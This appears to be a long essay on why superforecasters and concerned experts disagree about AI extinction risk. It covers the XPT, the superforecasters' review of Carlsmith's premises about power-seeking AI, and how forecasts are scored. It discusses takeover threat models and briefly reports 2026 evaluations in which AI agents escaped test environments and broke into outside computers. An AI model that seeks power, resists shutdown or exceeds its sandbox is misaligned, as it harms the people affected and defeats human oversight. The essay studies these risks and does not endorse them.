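In the 2023 collaboration, both sides gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If nearly all of the risk comes from worlds with powerful AI, each side's forecast given powerful AI is its overall forecast divided by 0.9, which is about 0.13% for the median skeptic and 22% for the median concerned participant. The ratio between the two forecasts is still 167, so disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explains essentially none of the gap.

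The skeptics who said that 2100 was too soon meant too soon for AI that could kill everyone. They could expect machines to do nearly all office work by 2080 and still think that taking over the world would require abilities that machines would take much longer to acquire. This is a legitimate position on premise 1, which concerns the kinds of work that bring power. But it needs its own defence, because the failure of earlier AGI predictions doesn't show that the step from AGI to something far stronger will be slow.

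The pace of AI progress affects how worried people are. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of this by 2100 as 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The fivefold difference is considerable, and similar to the effect of assuming AGI on the XPT superforecasters' estimate, but it is small compared with a ratio of 167.

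The effect of pace may be larger than fivefold. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the panel's slow scenario already describes something close to AGI by 2030. If the panelists read it that way, they never gave a forecast for a world in which AI stalls, and 2% is too high for that world.

These figures also suggest that the XPT's experts were unusually worried. They gave a 12% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular pace of progress, while the panel's broader group of experts gave 10% even when told to assume rapid progress. The panel's estimate for slow progress was 2%, almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%.

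### Which parts of the objection survive

A few of the statements were misinformed when people made them. By 2022, recent forecasts of near-term AI progress had been too low, so it was wrong to apply Kurzweil's record to everybody who expected rapid improvement. The forecaster who called deep learning a dead end treated an open debate as settled. The claim that AI needs a much better understanding of the human mind has also held up badly, since systems reached Olympiad gold without it, though it could still be true of AGI.

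Discounting enthusiasts because they are usually wrong was a defensible method that gave a bad answer. People had been predicting human-level AI for decades, and someone who ignored them all would have been right every time. The method also worked in the XPT for hydrogen and carbon capture. But a forecaster who relies on it can't tell when enthusiasts are right without looking at what the systems can do. McCluskey complained that he couldn't get other superforecasters to look closely enough at this. The resolved questions support him on that point, but they don't show that he was right about extinction.

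A narrower form of the technical objection still holds up. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes a conversation between François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet, long a skeptic about rapid progress, had shortened his timelines because researchers had made headway on the obstacles he thought most important. Patel had grown more doubtful because people learn continuously on the job and he saw no easy way to make models do the same. His objection is much harder to dismiss than the "dead end" objection because he identified a missing ability and explained why it matters for replacing workers. Someone can also hold his view while accepting every benchmark result.

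One of the two domain experts among the 2023 skeptics argued similarly in a comment at Astral Codex Ten. He had written an essay on why he expected AI to automate jobs only gradually, and he thought the same reasoning applied to extinction, because getting most of the way to either is much easier than getting all the way. Rapid gains on tests are compatible with this, since a system can pass most exams long before it can run a company unaided. But the argument is weaker for extinction than for jobs, because a power-seeking system might need to be good at only a few things, while replacing all workers requires AI to do every job, including the awkward ones.

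### Whether superforecasters have changed their extinction estimates

At least three superforecasters among the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration slightly raised their forecasts of existential catastrophe, and at least two slightly lowered theirs. An XPT participant who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% said in 2023 that the figure would now probably be in the 30s, but it isn't clear whether the institute had counted this person as a superforecaster.

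The institute's summaries of its 2026 surveys don't include a new superforecaster estimate for extinction to compare with the 0.38% from 2022. The survey on major risks asked about catastrophes and smaller disasters instead. Superforecasters gave a 70% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, but this is little evidence of whether they expect it to kill everyone.

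Forecasts by AI systems are further, weaker evidence. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These systems learned from human writing, including forecasts, so their estimates aren't an independent check on the superforecasters.

The 2026 timelines allow a rough calculation of how far superforecasters should have moved if they changed their minds only about pace. Superforecasters give AGI by 2100 an 80% probability, with a median date of 2047 if it comes. The experts, whose median is 2050, see a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it comes before 2100. If the superforecasters' dates are spread out similarly, they should put AGI by 2070 at about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Multiplying this by the 1% probability of extinction given AGI by 2070, from the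 survey after the XPT, gives a 0.6% probability of extinction, plus a little for worlds where AGI arrives later. The two surveys defined AGI differently and asked different people, so the figure is only illustrative. It is nearly three times the 0.225% that superforecasters gave in the earlier survey, and less than a third of the experts' 2%.

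## The objection that long chains of argument deserve little weight

Some skeptics distrusted the case for AI risk because of the kind of argument it is. In the 2023 collaboration, Gus objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence", and Claire said there were many steps between the present and extinction, a lot of them unlikely. Blake thought the concerned side spent too much time "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" and cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Y2K is an awkward precedent because programmers spent years repairing software beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the fear was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

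Stella, a concerned participant, stated the objection more fully than most skeptics did. She wrote that the arguments have several steps without direct evidence and use vague concepts like "intelligence", and that such arguments are often wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that many skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived. In a survey, participants estimated when AI would become the main force deciding the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics.

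### Multiplying the steps

A prediction that needs several things to happen is less likely than any one of them. Forecasters routinely account for this, and AI forecasters now do too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that gave a 7% chance to US respiratory infections halving by 2040. It cited a "conjunctive chain of requirements", in which a treatment would have to work against more than 200 viruses, pass its final trials, win approval and reach a mass market in time.

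Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose a thief can rob a museum only if the alarm fails, the cameras fail and the guard misses him. The alarm and the cameras each fail on 1% of nights, and the guard misses 10% of intruders. Multiplying these gives one chance in 100,000. But if a power cut disables the alarm and the cameras together on 0.5% of nights, the thief's chance is at least 0.5% × 10%, or one in 2,000, which is fifty times higher.

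An AI system that gets past one safeguard is probably good at getting past safeguards, so success at one step should raise the estimated probability of the next. One step can also make the next less likely. A disaster that costs a trillion dollars would alarm governments, which might stop the next system before it did anything worse. A skeptic who lists a dozen steps has to allow for both effects.

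### Writing survival as the chain

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thinks dividing the problem into steps this way biases the answer. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100% because it feels overconfident, and the more steps a forecaster lists, the more this hesitation lowers the result. Forecasters call this the multi-stage fallacy.

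For example, someone who normally gets to work on time has to wake up, be well, find her keys, catch the bus, and so on. If a cautious forecaster lists ten such steps and gives each 90%, her chance of arriving on time comes out as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Her actual rate would be more like 97%. The forecaster knows every relevant fact about her morning but is still badly wrong, because most of the steps deserved more than 99%.

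Soares also thought it might be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, developed this point by comparing the problem to a board game in which good players work towards positions they can hold. He wanted forecasters to ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody will ever deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity. He thought Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to picture one system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would take over.

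The number of developers matters here. If twenty organisations could build a dangerous system and each has a 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all twenty are careful enough is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A skeptic can answer that one careless developer wouldn't cause a catastrophe if the other nineteen can contain the damage, and that the twenty would learn from each other's accidents. Both replies are reasonable, but they are empirical claims, and counting the steps to extinction doesn't establish either of them.

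Carlsmith replied to Lifland that asking about good outcomes would bring in too much, including misuse of safe systems and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it is important to have a state in which nobody deploys a disempowering system, and that his report could have stressed this need. Lifland accepted that the wider question was harder but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

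Multiplying the steps to catastrophe is no more correct than multiplying the steps to survival, and a forecaster can do both to check that the results add up to 100%. Someone who gets 1% for catastrophe and 66% for survival has left 33% unassigned, so at least one of the chains must contain numbers that are too low. The skeptics left this argument out when they summarised the concerned side's case, so probably few of them had tried the check.

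### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's premises

The best test of how superforecasters handle a chain of steps is their review of Carlsmith's report. His employer, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment to fund it. Twenty-one superforecasters first worked alone in September 2022. Good Judgment later put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other. Other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the results, including the original 21 forecasters' probabilities.

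Each premise assumes the ones before it, and all of them concern events by 2070. The table shows the superforecasters' medians, with Lifland's figures for comparison.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and understands its situation is feasible | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
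| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 30% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 30% | 0.3% | 1% |

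Lifland's estimates show that an argument with six premises doesn't have to produce a low probability. He criticized the structure but still got 30% from it, six times Carlsmith's figure, by giving high probabilities where he thought they were justified. He put the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe at 35% to 40%, so by his estimates the six premises leave out some of the risk.

The superforecasters' 2023 medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith's estimates. So even if they had been certain that people would build such systems, want to use them and find safe ones much harder to make, multiplying their estimates would have given a risk of only 0.5%, half of the 1% they gave when asked for the overall probability.

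### Why the multiplied figures don't match the overall ones

A gap like this can arise even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge a scenario with two steps. One gives the steps 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. Their overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%, which understates the group's median forecast by a factor of nine.

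Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give too high a figure. In 2022 the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their overall median of 0.3%. By May 2023 the multiplied figure was about a fifth of the overall one. If the chain always lowered forecasters' estimates, as the multi-stage fallacy implies, the multiplied figure should have been lower both times.

In the 2022 answers, at least twelve of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall estimate that is roughly the product of their own six answers. They presumably multiplied, so their overall figures don't show what they would have said without the chain. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* notes that the superforecasters got the same survey as his earlier reviewers, plus a question about the multi-stage fallacy, on whether multiplying gave a very different answer from estimating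 the overall probability directly.

Two forecasters' overall estimates do differ greatly from the product of their premises. One forecaster's premises multiply to 0.007%, against an overall estimate of 5%, and the other's multiply to 0.4%, against 15%. The first gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and the second gave them 40%, 15% and 10%. Both sequences look like estimates of the probability of the whole story up to that point, when the forecasters were asked for the probability of each step given the ones before. This explanation fits the numbers better than the possibility that they noticed the chain had misled them and corrected for it.

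If so, these two misunderstood the form rather than the argument, and their answers made the group look more skeptical about the late premises than it was. The same misunderstanding could help explain why, in May 2023, the median for the last premise fell from 76.5% to 40% while the overall estimate tripled. This is a guess, though, because different people took part in the two rounds.

Some of the smallest numbers were also less precise than they looked. Good Judgment's original data listed one forecaster's answer to several questions as 0.01%. Carlsmith read the forecaster's review and thought it meant things like "less than 0.5%" or no answer, so he changed the entries.

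The superforecasters also answered a question that didn't involve the six premises. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% probability that by 2200 humanity would have gone extinct, or lost most of its potential, because it lost control of AGI. This is compatible with their 1% estimate for 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% probability, so if nearly all the danger by 2070 depends on AGI existing by then, their 1% becomes about 2.5% if AGI exists by then. The other 3.5 points could come from the extra 130 years and from routes the six premises leave out. The two answers also fit the survey after the XPT, in which superforecasters put most of the danger after 2100.

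The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% for Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith points out that the definitions differ, so the two estimates don't contradict each other, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. AI that can plan and understands its situation might fall well short of AGI. If the superforecasters meant this, many of the systems they had in mind were weaker than the ones Carlsmith feared, which would give them good reason to doubt that such systems could disempower anyone.

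### Which premises the superforecasters doubted

Superforecasters disagreed with each other more than the medians suggest. In 2022 their overall estimates ran from zero to 15%, and forecasters with nearly the same overall estimate had often reached it by rejecting different premises. One put the risk at 0.04%, mainly because they gave the AI only a 9% chance of being feasible by 2070 and then a 2% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage. Assuming all that, the same forecaster gave disempowerment a 50% chance. Another put the risk at 0.1% while giving feasibility 90% and strong incentives 99%, because they gave disempowerment only 1%.

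Nine of the 21 put the probability of feasibility at 80% or more, and five put it at 20% or less. Those five might have had the same doubts about current methods that some XPT teams wrote down. Most of the 21 thought there would be strong incentives to build such systems if they were feasible.

**The difficulty of building safe systems.** The median was 50%, but answers ranged from 5% to 100%. One of the two people who gave 100% was sure that dangerous systems would be much easier to build than safe ones and that developers would find them attractive, but put the chance that they would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at 0.001%. People could conceivably detect every dangerous system in time, but it seems more likely that the forecaster didn't take the earlier answers into account, which is the mistake the survey's extra question warned about.

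A third of the forecasters gave disempowerment a probability of 1% or less. Reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had recruited earlier offered some reasons for low figures. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved extremely suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. He expected many competing AI systems, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from AI itself.

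Another written objection was that the argument tacitly assumes a single dominant AI. Carlsmith replied by distinguishing two claims. The first is that a single misaligned system will be far more capable than everyone else. The second is that misaligned systems in general will be much more capable than the people and controllable tools opposing them, unless somebody finds a way of aligning AI that works at scale and doesn't put its users at a disadvantage. Only the first claim requires a dominant system. A forecaster who relied on competition between AI systems would have to explain why enough of the competitors would side with humanity.

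Nine forecasters gave at least 95% to the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, eight gave it 20% or less, and four fell in between. Neither median, 76.5% or 40%, therefore describes many of them. The split suggests that people were answering different questions. Someone who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction could reasonably give a low number, since people can lose power permanently and stay alive. Carlsmith's definition also included the loss of most of humanity's potential. Other forecasters may have understood that and thought a world run by AI could still be good. Aschenbrenner gave a version of this reason, that systems that escape correction would probably have values only subtly different from the intended ones. One forecaster gave an overall estimate of "20% or around 0%", which looks like an attempt to answer under two meanings.

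Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 superforecasters as AI experts. Their median overall estimate was 0.15%, while the median among the non-experts who gave a single number was 0.35%. The groups are tiny and the label doesn't show how much anyone knew about machine learning, but the comparison gives no evidence that those who knew the most about AI were the most worried.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

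Carlsmith lowered his confidence a little after the review. The written arguments he had read had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to the forecasts alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill counts for less.

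He accepted one reason to lower his estimate at least slightly. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low numbers have to make him less worried. Suppose he had started at 5%, expected low numbers with 75% probability, and would have gone up to 8% on seeing high ones. Then his estimate after seeing low ones should be 4%, since 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%. The change should be smaller when the result is less surprising, and he thought he would have expected this one.

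This is sound, but another of his remarks weakens his first reason. He suspected that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh considerations everyone already knows, and that this may be where good forecasters have their biggest advantage. If he is right, reading the reviews for new arguments is a poor way to find out what the superforecasters know. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may be good at telling which are serious but bad at explaining how. Doctors, however, learn whether their patients recovered, while superforecasters, like everyone else, have had no such feedback on forecasts about the end of the world.

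Carlsmith's position has the same weakness as theirs. He can't show that his weights are better, and he built the argument they were reviewing.

### Whether distrust of theory is a misunderstanding

Someone who can state the case for AI risk may still give it little weight because they think long arguments of this kind usually fail. That is informed disagreement, and there is a good case for reasoning this way. Each step in a long argument about the future may look plausible, but the person making the argument usually can't test any of the steps, and vague words can shift in meaning between them. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the collaboration, a superforecaster compared this with academic philosophy, where many arguments have plausible premises and thoroughly convince their proponents but don't produce agreement. People who have watched this for years learn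 not to be impressed by an argument just because they can't find the mistake.

But a poor record justifies only a limited discount. Suppose that 2% of elaborate arguments for a coming disaster are right, and that a careful reader finds 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones convincing. Out of 1,000 such arguments, 18 of the 20 right ones and 196 of the 980 wrong ones will convince the reader. An argument that convinces this reader therefore has an 18 in 214 chance of being right, or about 8%. To get down to 0.1%, the reader would have to think that only about one such argument in 4,500 is right. Nobody has counted how many are right, and it would be hard to find 4,500 serious arguments for human extinction to count. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% probably needs other reasons as well, such as doubts about particular premises. A reader who isn't convinced by the argument can go lower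 than 8%.

The same superforecaster was more impressed by a short argument that creating a new class of agents more powerful than people could end with those agents in control. This is close to the concerned participants' point about large mammals. Because the argument has far fewer steps, the objection to long chains barely applies, and a skeptic has to dispute the analogy instead. The superforecaster did, calling it quite weak because people get to design the new agents.

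The argument against distrusting theory is that, for unprecedented events, theory comes before any demonstration. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a chain reaction would follow. He knew of no such element, and his first candidates were wrong. A forecaster who asked for a demonstration would have waited until 1942, when a chain reaction first ran in Chicago, less than three years before the bombing of Hiroshima. But believing every story about atomic energy in 1933 would also have led a forecaster to wrongly expect atomic cars.

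Distrusting theory is reasonable if evidence will arrive in time to act on it. Most skeptics seem to think it will, and concerned participants named this as one of the skeptics' better arguments. Teshi argued that superintelligent AI "won't catch us completely by surprise" because people will have time for trial and error. But that is also an untested theory about AI, as is the claim that extinction requires a dozen separate steps. A skeptic who assigns a probability to each step and multiplies them is also relying on a long chain of untested estimates.

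The skeptics' long-range forecasts suggest that distrust of theory explains only part of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The median skeptic gave these a 30% probability and the median concerned participant 40%. No evidence about the year 2700 exists, so any forecast of 30% has to rest on theory. The outcomes are broader than extinction and include harm from people misusing AI, which takes less theory to predict than harm from power-seeking machines. Still, a group that gave speculative arguments no weight would hardly have reached 30%. The skeptics give these arguments a good deal of weight over a thousand years but very little before 2100, a difference that their belief in slow change helps explain.

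### What would move the skeptics

Distrust of theory is easy to test if the person who holds it says in advance what evidence would count. With the organisers' help, the participants in the collaboration came up with about 250 possible cruxes and forecast the most promising. The skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research. Near-term economic effects, though widely discussed, mattered little to either side. Both sides would have learned a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

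One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Finding these abilities would have made the skeptics more worried, and not finding them after years of further progress would have made the concerned participants less worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This average weights each possible answer by how likely it was.

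Forecasters with very low forecasts expect small changes partly because of arithmetic. A forecaster at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. It would therefore be wrong to read small expected changes as stubbornness.

By late 2026, evaluators including METR had examined cases in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations' computers. Evaluators had also seen models attack simulated targets without being told to. Skeptics had asked for demonstrations of this kind, and these came earlier than many of them expected. They cover only part of the crux, which stays open until 2030. An agent that breaks into a computer has acquired something it wasn't given, but it hasn't shown that it could keep copies of itself running or survive a determined effort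 to switch it off.

Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that participants might interpret such evidence differently. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine that a positive finding means something alarming, while someone who doesn't will expect the criteria to be met on a technicality. The 2026 cases allow both readings. A skeptic can say that the agents were taking part in security tests, where breaking into things was roughly the task, and that their operators found out and stopped them. A concerned reader can say that the operators found out only after the break-ins had happened. Both accounts would be accurate, and to settle the matter the two readers would have to say beforehand what a system would need to do next.

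## What the objections show about generalists' competence on conceptual questions

Two people can agree on every fact about the 2026 break-ins and still disagree about whether they make human extinction more likely. To settle that, they have to judge an argument, including whether its conclusion follows and whether a word like "goal" keeps the same meaning throughout. Superforecasters have proved that they can assign accurate probabilities to events, which is a different skill. If it carries over to judging arguments, their 0.38% estimate deserves a lot of weight even from people who find their written reasons poor; otherwise, it is only the opinion of intelligent outsiders.

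### How forecasting differs from judging arguments

In an old joke, nothing is better than eternal happiness, and a ham sandwich is better than nothing, so a ham sandwich is better than eternal happiness. The conclusion is obviously wrong, but the mistake is harder to find. "Nothing" means "no thing that exists" in the first premise and "having no food" in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

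Someone can sensibly reject the joke argument that a ham sandwich is better than eternal happiness without finding its mistake. Superforecasters who reject the argument for AI risk because its conclusion is so extreme are doing much the same thing. But the joke is safe to dismiss only because everyone already knows how good ham sandwiches are. Nobody has that kind of independent knowledge about whether AI will kill everyone, so a forecaster who can't find a mistake in the argument has less reason to assume there is one.

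Tournaments give forecasters little practice at finding such mistakes. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) quotes a typical question, whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. The organisers had chosen a type of missile and a deadline, so nobody had to argue about what counted as a provocation, and everyone knew the answer by October. The terms in the argument for AI risk aren't defined this precisely. When Good Judgment asked whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the superforecasters split into two camps, probably because they understood the words differently.

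The Good Judgment Project's training had the same emphasis. Its ten-item checklist included finding comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), hunting for information, learning from past mistakes, and identifying the powerful people and the rules that institutions follow. No item was about whether an argument is valid or its terms are clear. The training achieved its purpose of making forecasters more accurate.

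Tournaments also leave little time for any one question. According to *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, nearly all have had more than 30 questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Some elite forecasters who gave talks about their reasoning reported spending longer on the talk than they would on a typical tournament question. Finding the two or three facts that matter and moving on works well in a tournament, but it helps less with a long argument whose weak point may be a single word.

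There is some reason to think the skills overlap. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that superforecasters weigh opposing views more than other people do partly because they are better at correcting themselves, as measured by the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its best-known question asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. People who do well on this test distrust answers that merely feel right, which should help them with arguments too. But anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball question with a little arithmetic, and the argument for AI risk can't be checked that way.

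In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the Good Judgment Project had shown that ordinary people could sometimes match or beat experts, but hadn't looked at how good their explanations were. Researchers have since studied whether the forecasters' writing is related to their accuracy.

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasters to be more accurate if they compared a case with similar ones and took opposing considerations seriously. On a question about North Korean missiles, one forecaster made such a comparison by noting when the country had last launched such a missile, while another speculated that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Forecasters who take opposing considerations seriously usually write "however" more than "moreover".

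Karvetski and colleagues used software to score the first rationale each forecaster wrote on each question, and compared the scores with the forecasters' accuracy. Their first study covered 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, and their second used four years of data from the Good Judgment Project. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores predicted accuracy perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict it.

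| Feature of the rationale | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Uses comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighs opposing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did. But even the highest correlation, 0.32, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. The software would also pick out the superforecaster's rationale only about 64% of the time when given one from a superforecaster and one from a member of an ordinary trained team.

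The study also found that judging forecasters on their rationales did little for their accuracy. In one condition, the organisers judged them on how well their rationales followed the training checklist. These forecasters wrote about 21 more words on average, but their accuracy improved less than half as much as it did from training. The XPT's prize for persuasive rationales may likewise have improved the written arguments without improving the forecasts.

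Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, found similar habits on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They compared the 500 most accurate of about 2,300 forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The accurate group wrote longer justifications (about 69 words against 47), expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more, wrote less emotionally and referred to the past more. A program using only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

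The XPT's rationales on AI seem to share many of these features. One team arguing against extinction noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, twice the number who would have to survive to avoid extinction. Another compared remote peoples with raccoons, which humans haven't bothered to exterminate. A third wrote that AI might make a nuclear first strike more possible, less possible, or hardly affect it. These passages have the numbers, precedents and hedging that go with accuracy in other forecasting.

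That is only modest evidence that the forecasts were good. The teams' summaries combined several people's views, so they would contain opposing arguments even if no individual had weighed them. The worried forecasters also wrote in the same style. One made a similar comparison with the past, pointing out that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have thought the AI systems of 2022 very unlikely.

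The scores also don't measure whether an objection is relevant. The passage about the Sahara is a good argument that a few thousand people would survive, but it has no bearing on whether machines might take permanent control of everyone else. Software that looks for comparison classes would still give it a high score.

The AI question is unusual even on the features that the software does measure. A forecaster who wants to know how often North Korea tests missiles can count past tests, and most people would agree on what to count. For AI, skeptics look at earlier technologies and failed predictions of doom, while concerned people look at what happened to other species when humans arrived. Whether AI is more like a new technology or a new species is a conceptual question. Superforecasters are used to finding a comparison class, but their record gives little evidence that they would choose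 the right one here.

About 70% of the questions in Karvetski and colleagues' 2019 tournament were about politics and international relations, and only 4% were about technology. The researchers recommend testing whether their results also hold for debates about ideology and theory. The argument about AI risk is more like those debates than like a question about missiles.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

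For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict other people's forecasts. The aim was to reward good judgement without waiting to see what happened.

Suppose an organiser asks several teams how many people will live on Mars in 2200. She can't wait until then to score their answers, so she pays each team for predicting the other teams' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, its best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer and predict that.

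The method has experimental support. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring on actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But the researchers could check the answers to the questions they used, so the experiment can't show that reciprocal scoring works for questions about extinction.

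In the XPT, forecasters who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters who scored best put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among domain experts, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all the experts. Superforecasters also outscored the experts overall.

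Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters won because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they could have known each other's views through familiarity. Their win therefore doesn't show that the people with the best judgement were the least worried.

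That doesn't explain why the top-scoring experts were less worried than the other experts. One possibility is that people assume others think roughly as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may guess that superforecasters put it at 10%, although their median was 0.38%. An expert who was already skeptical would guess more accurately without having better judgment about AI.

The way the organisers measured mistakes could matter too. If a score simply adds up the percentage points by which guesses miss, someone who guesses 0% for both groups' extinction forecasts, which were 0.38% and 3%, is off by 3.38 points in total. Someone who guesses 10% and 20% is off by 26.62 points. Such a score would penalise people who overestimate others' concern much more than people who underestimate it.

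The method also works badly for arguments. If every team in the Mars example had read the same mistaken article, they would predict each other's answers perfectly. Similarly, people who had never considered whether survival requires many things to go right would agree with each other and earn high scores.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending the idea to other questions that lack an objective score, such as how insightful an explanation is. Predicting what other people will find insightful is a reasonable way to find explanations that a community values, but it can't show that the community is right to value them.

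### Skilled forecasters who were worried

Skill at forecasting doesn't seem to lead reliably to a low estimate of AI risk, since at least one other group of good forecasters didn't reach one. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, most of whom joined because they had very strong records on public forecasting sites. A few are also superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) reports that eleven members put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%.

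This figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT's. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared it with the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, but machines could take over without killing 10% of humanity, and people could use AI to kill that many without a takeover.

A better comparison comes from Carlsmith's report, because most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or at least skimmed it, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. The member who ran the survey had expected a great deal of skepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. The same year, the median superforecaster who reviewed the report for Good Judgment gave an overall estimate of 0.3%. Both groups had good forecasting records, yet nearly all of Samotsvety's estimates were at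 least sixteen times the superforecasters' median.

Samotsvety may have been biased towards worry, since some members joined through social connections and many were already effective altruists. To check, the group reported separate estimates for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. They put the chance of a takeover at 14%, well below the full group's 25% but still high. They were also slightly more confident than the full group that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, at 86% against 81%. With only five people, that difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that their lower takeover estimate didn't come from expecting slow progress.

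Even the five weren't independent of the others. They had chosen to join the group and had talked with its members, and several had since become more involved in effective altruism. Their 14% could reflect a better understanding of the argument or the influence of new friends. The superforecasters' views could also reflect either their understanding or their friends' influence.

Forecasters in Samotsvety estimated the probability of an AI takeover at anywhere from 3% to 91.5%. They had similar skills and had read much the same material, so neither forecasting skill nor exposure to the argument determines what someone will conclude about it.

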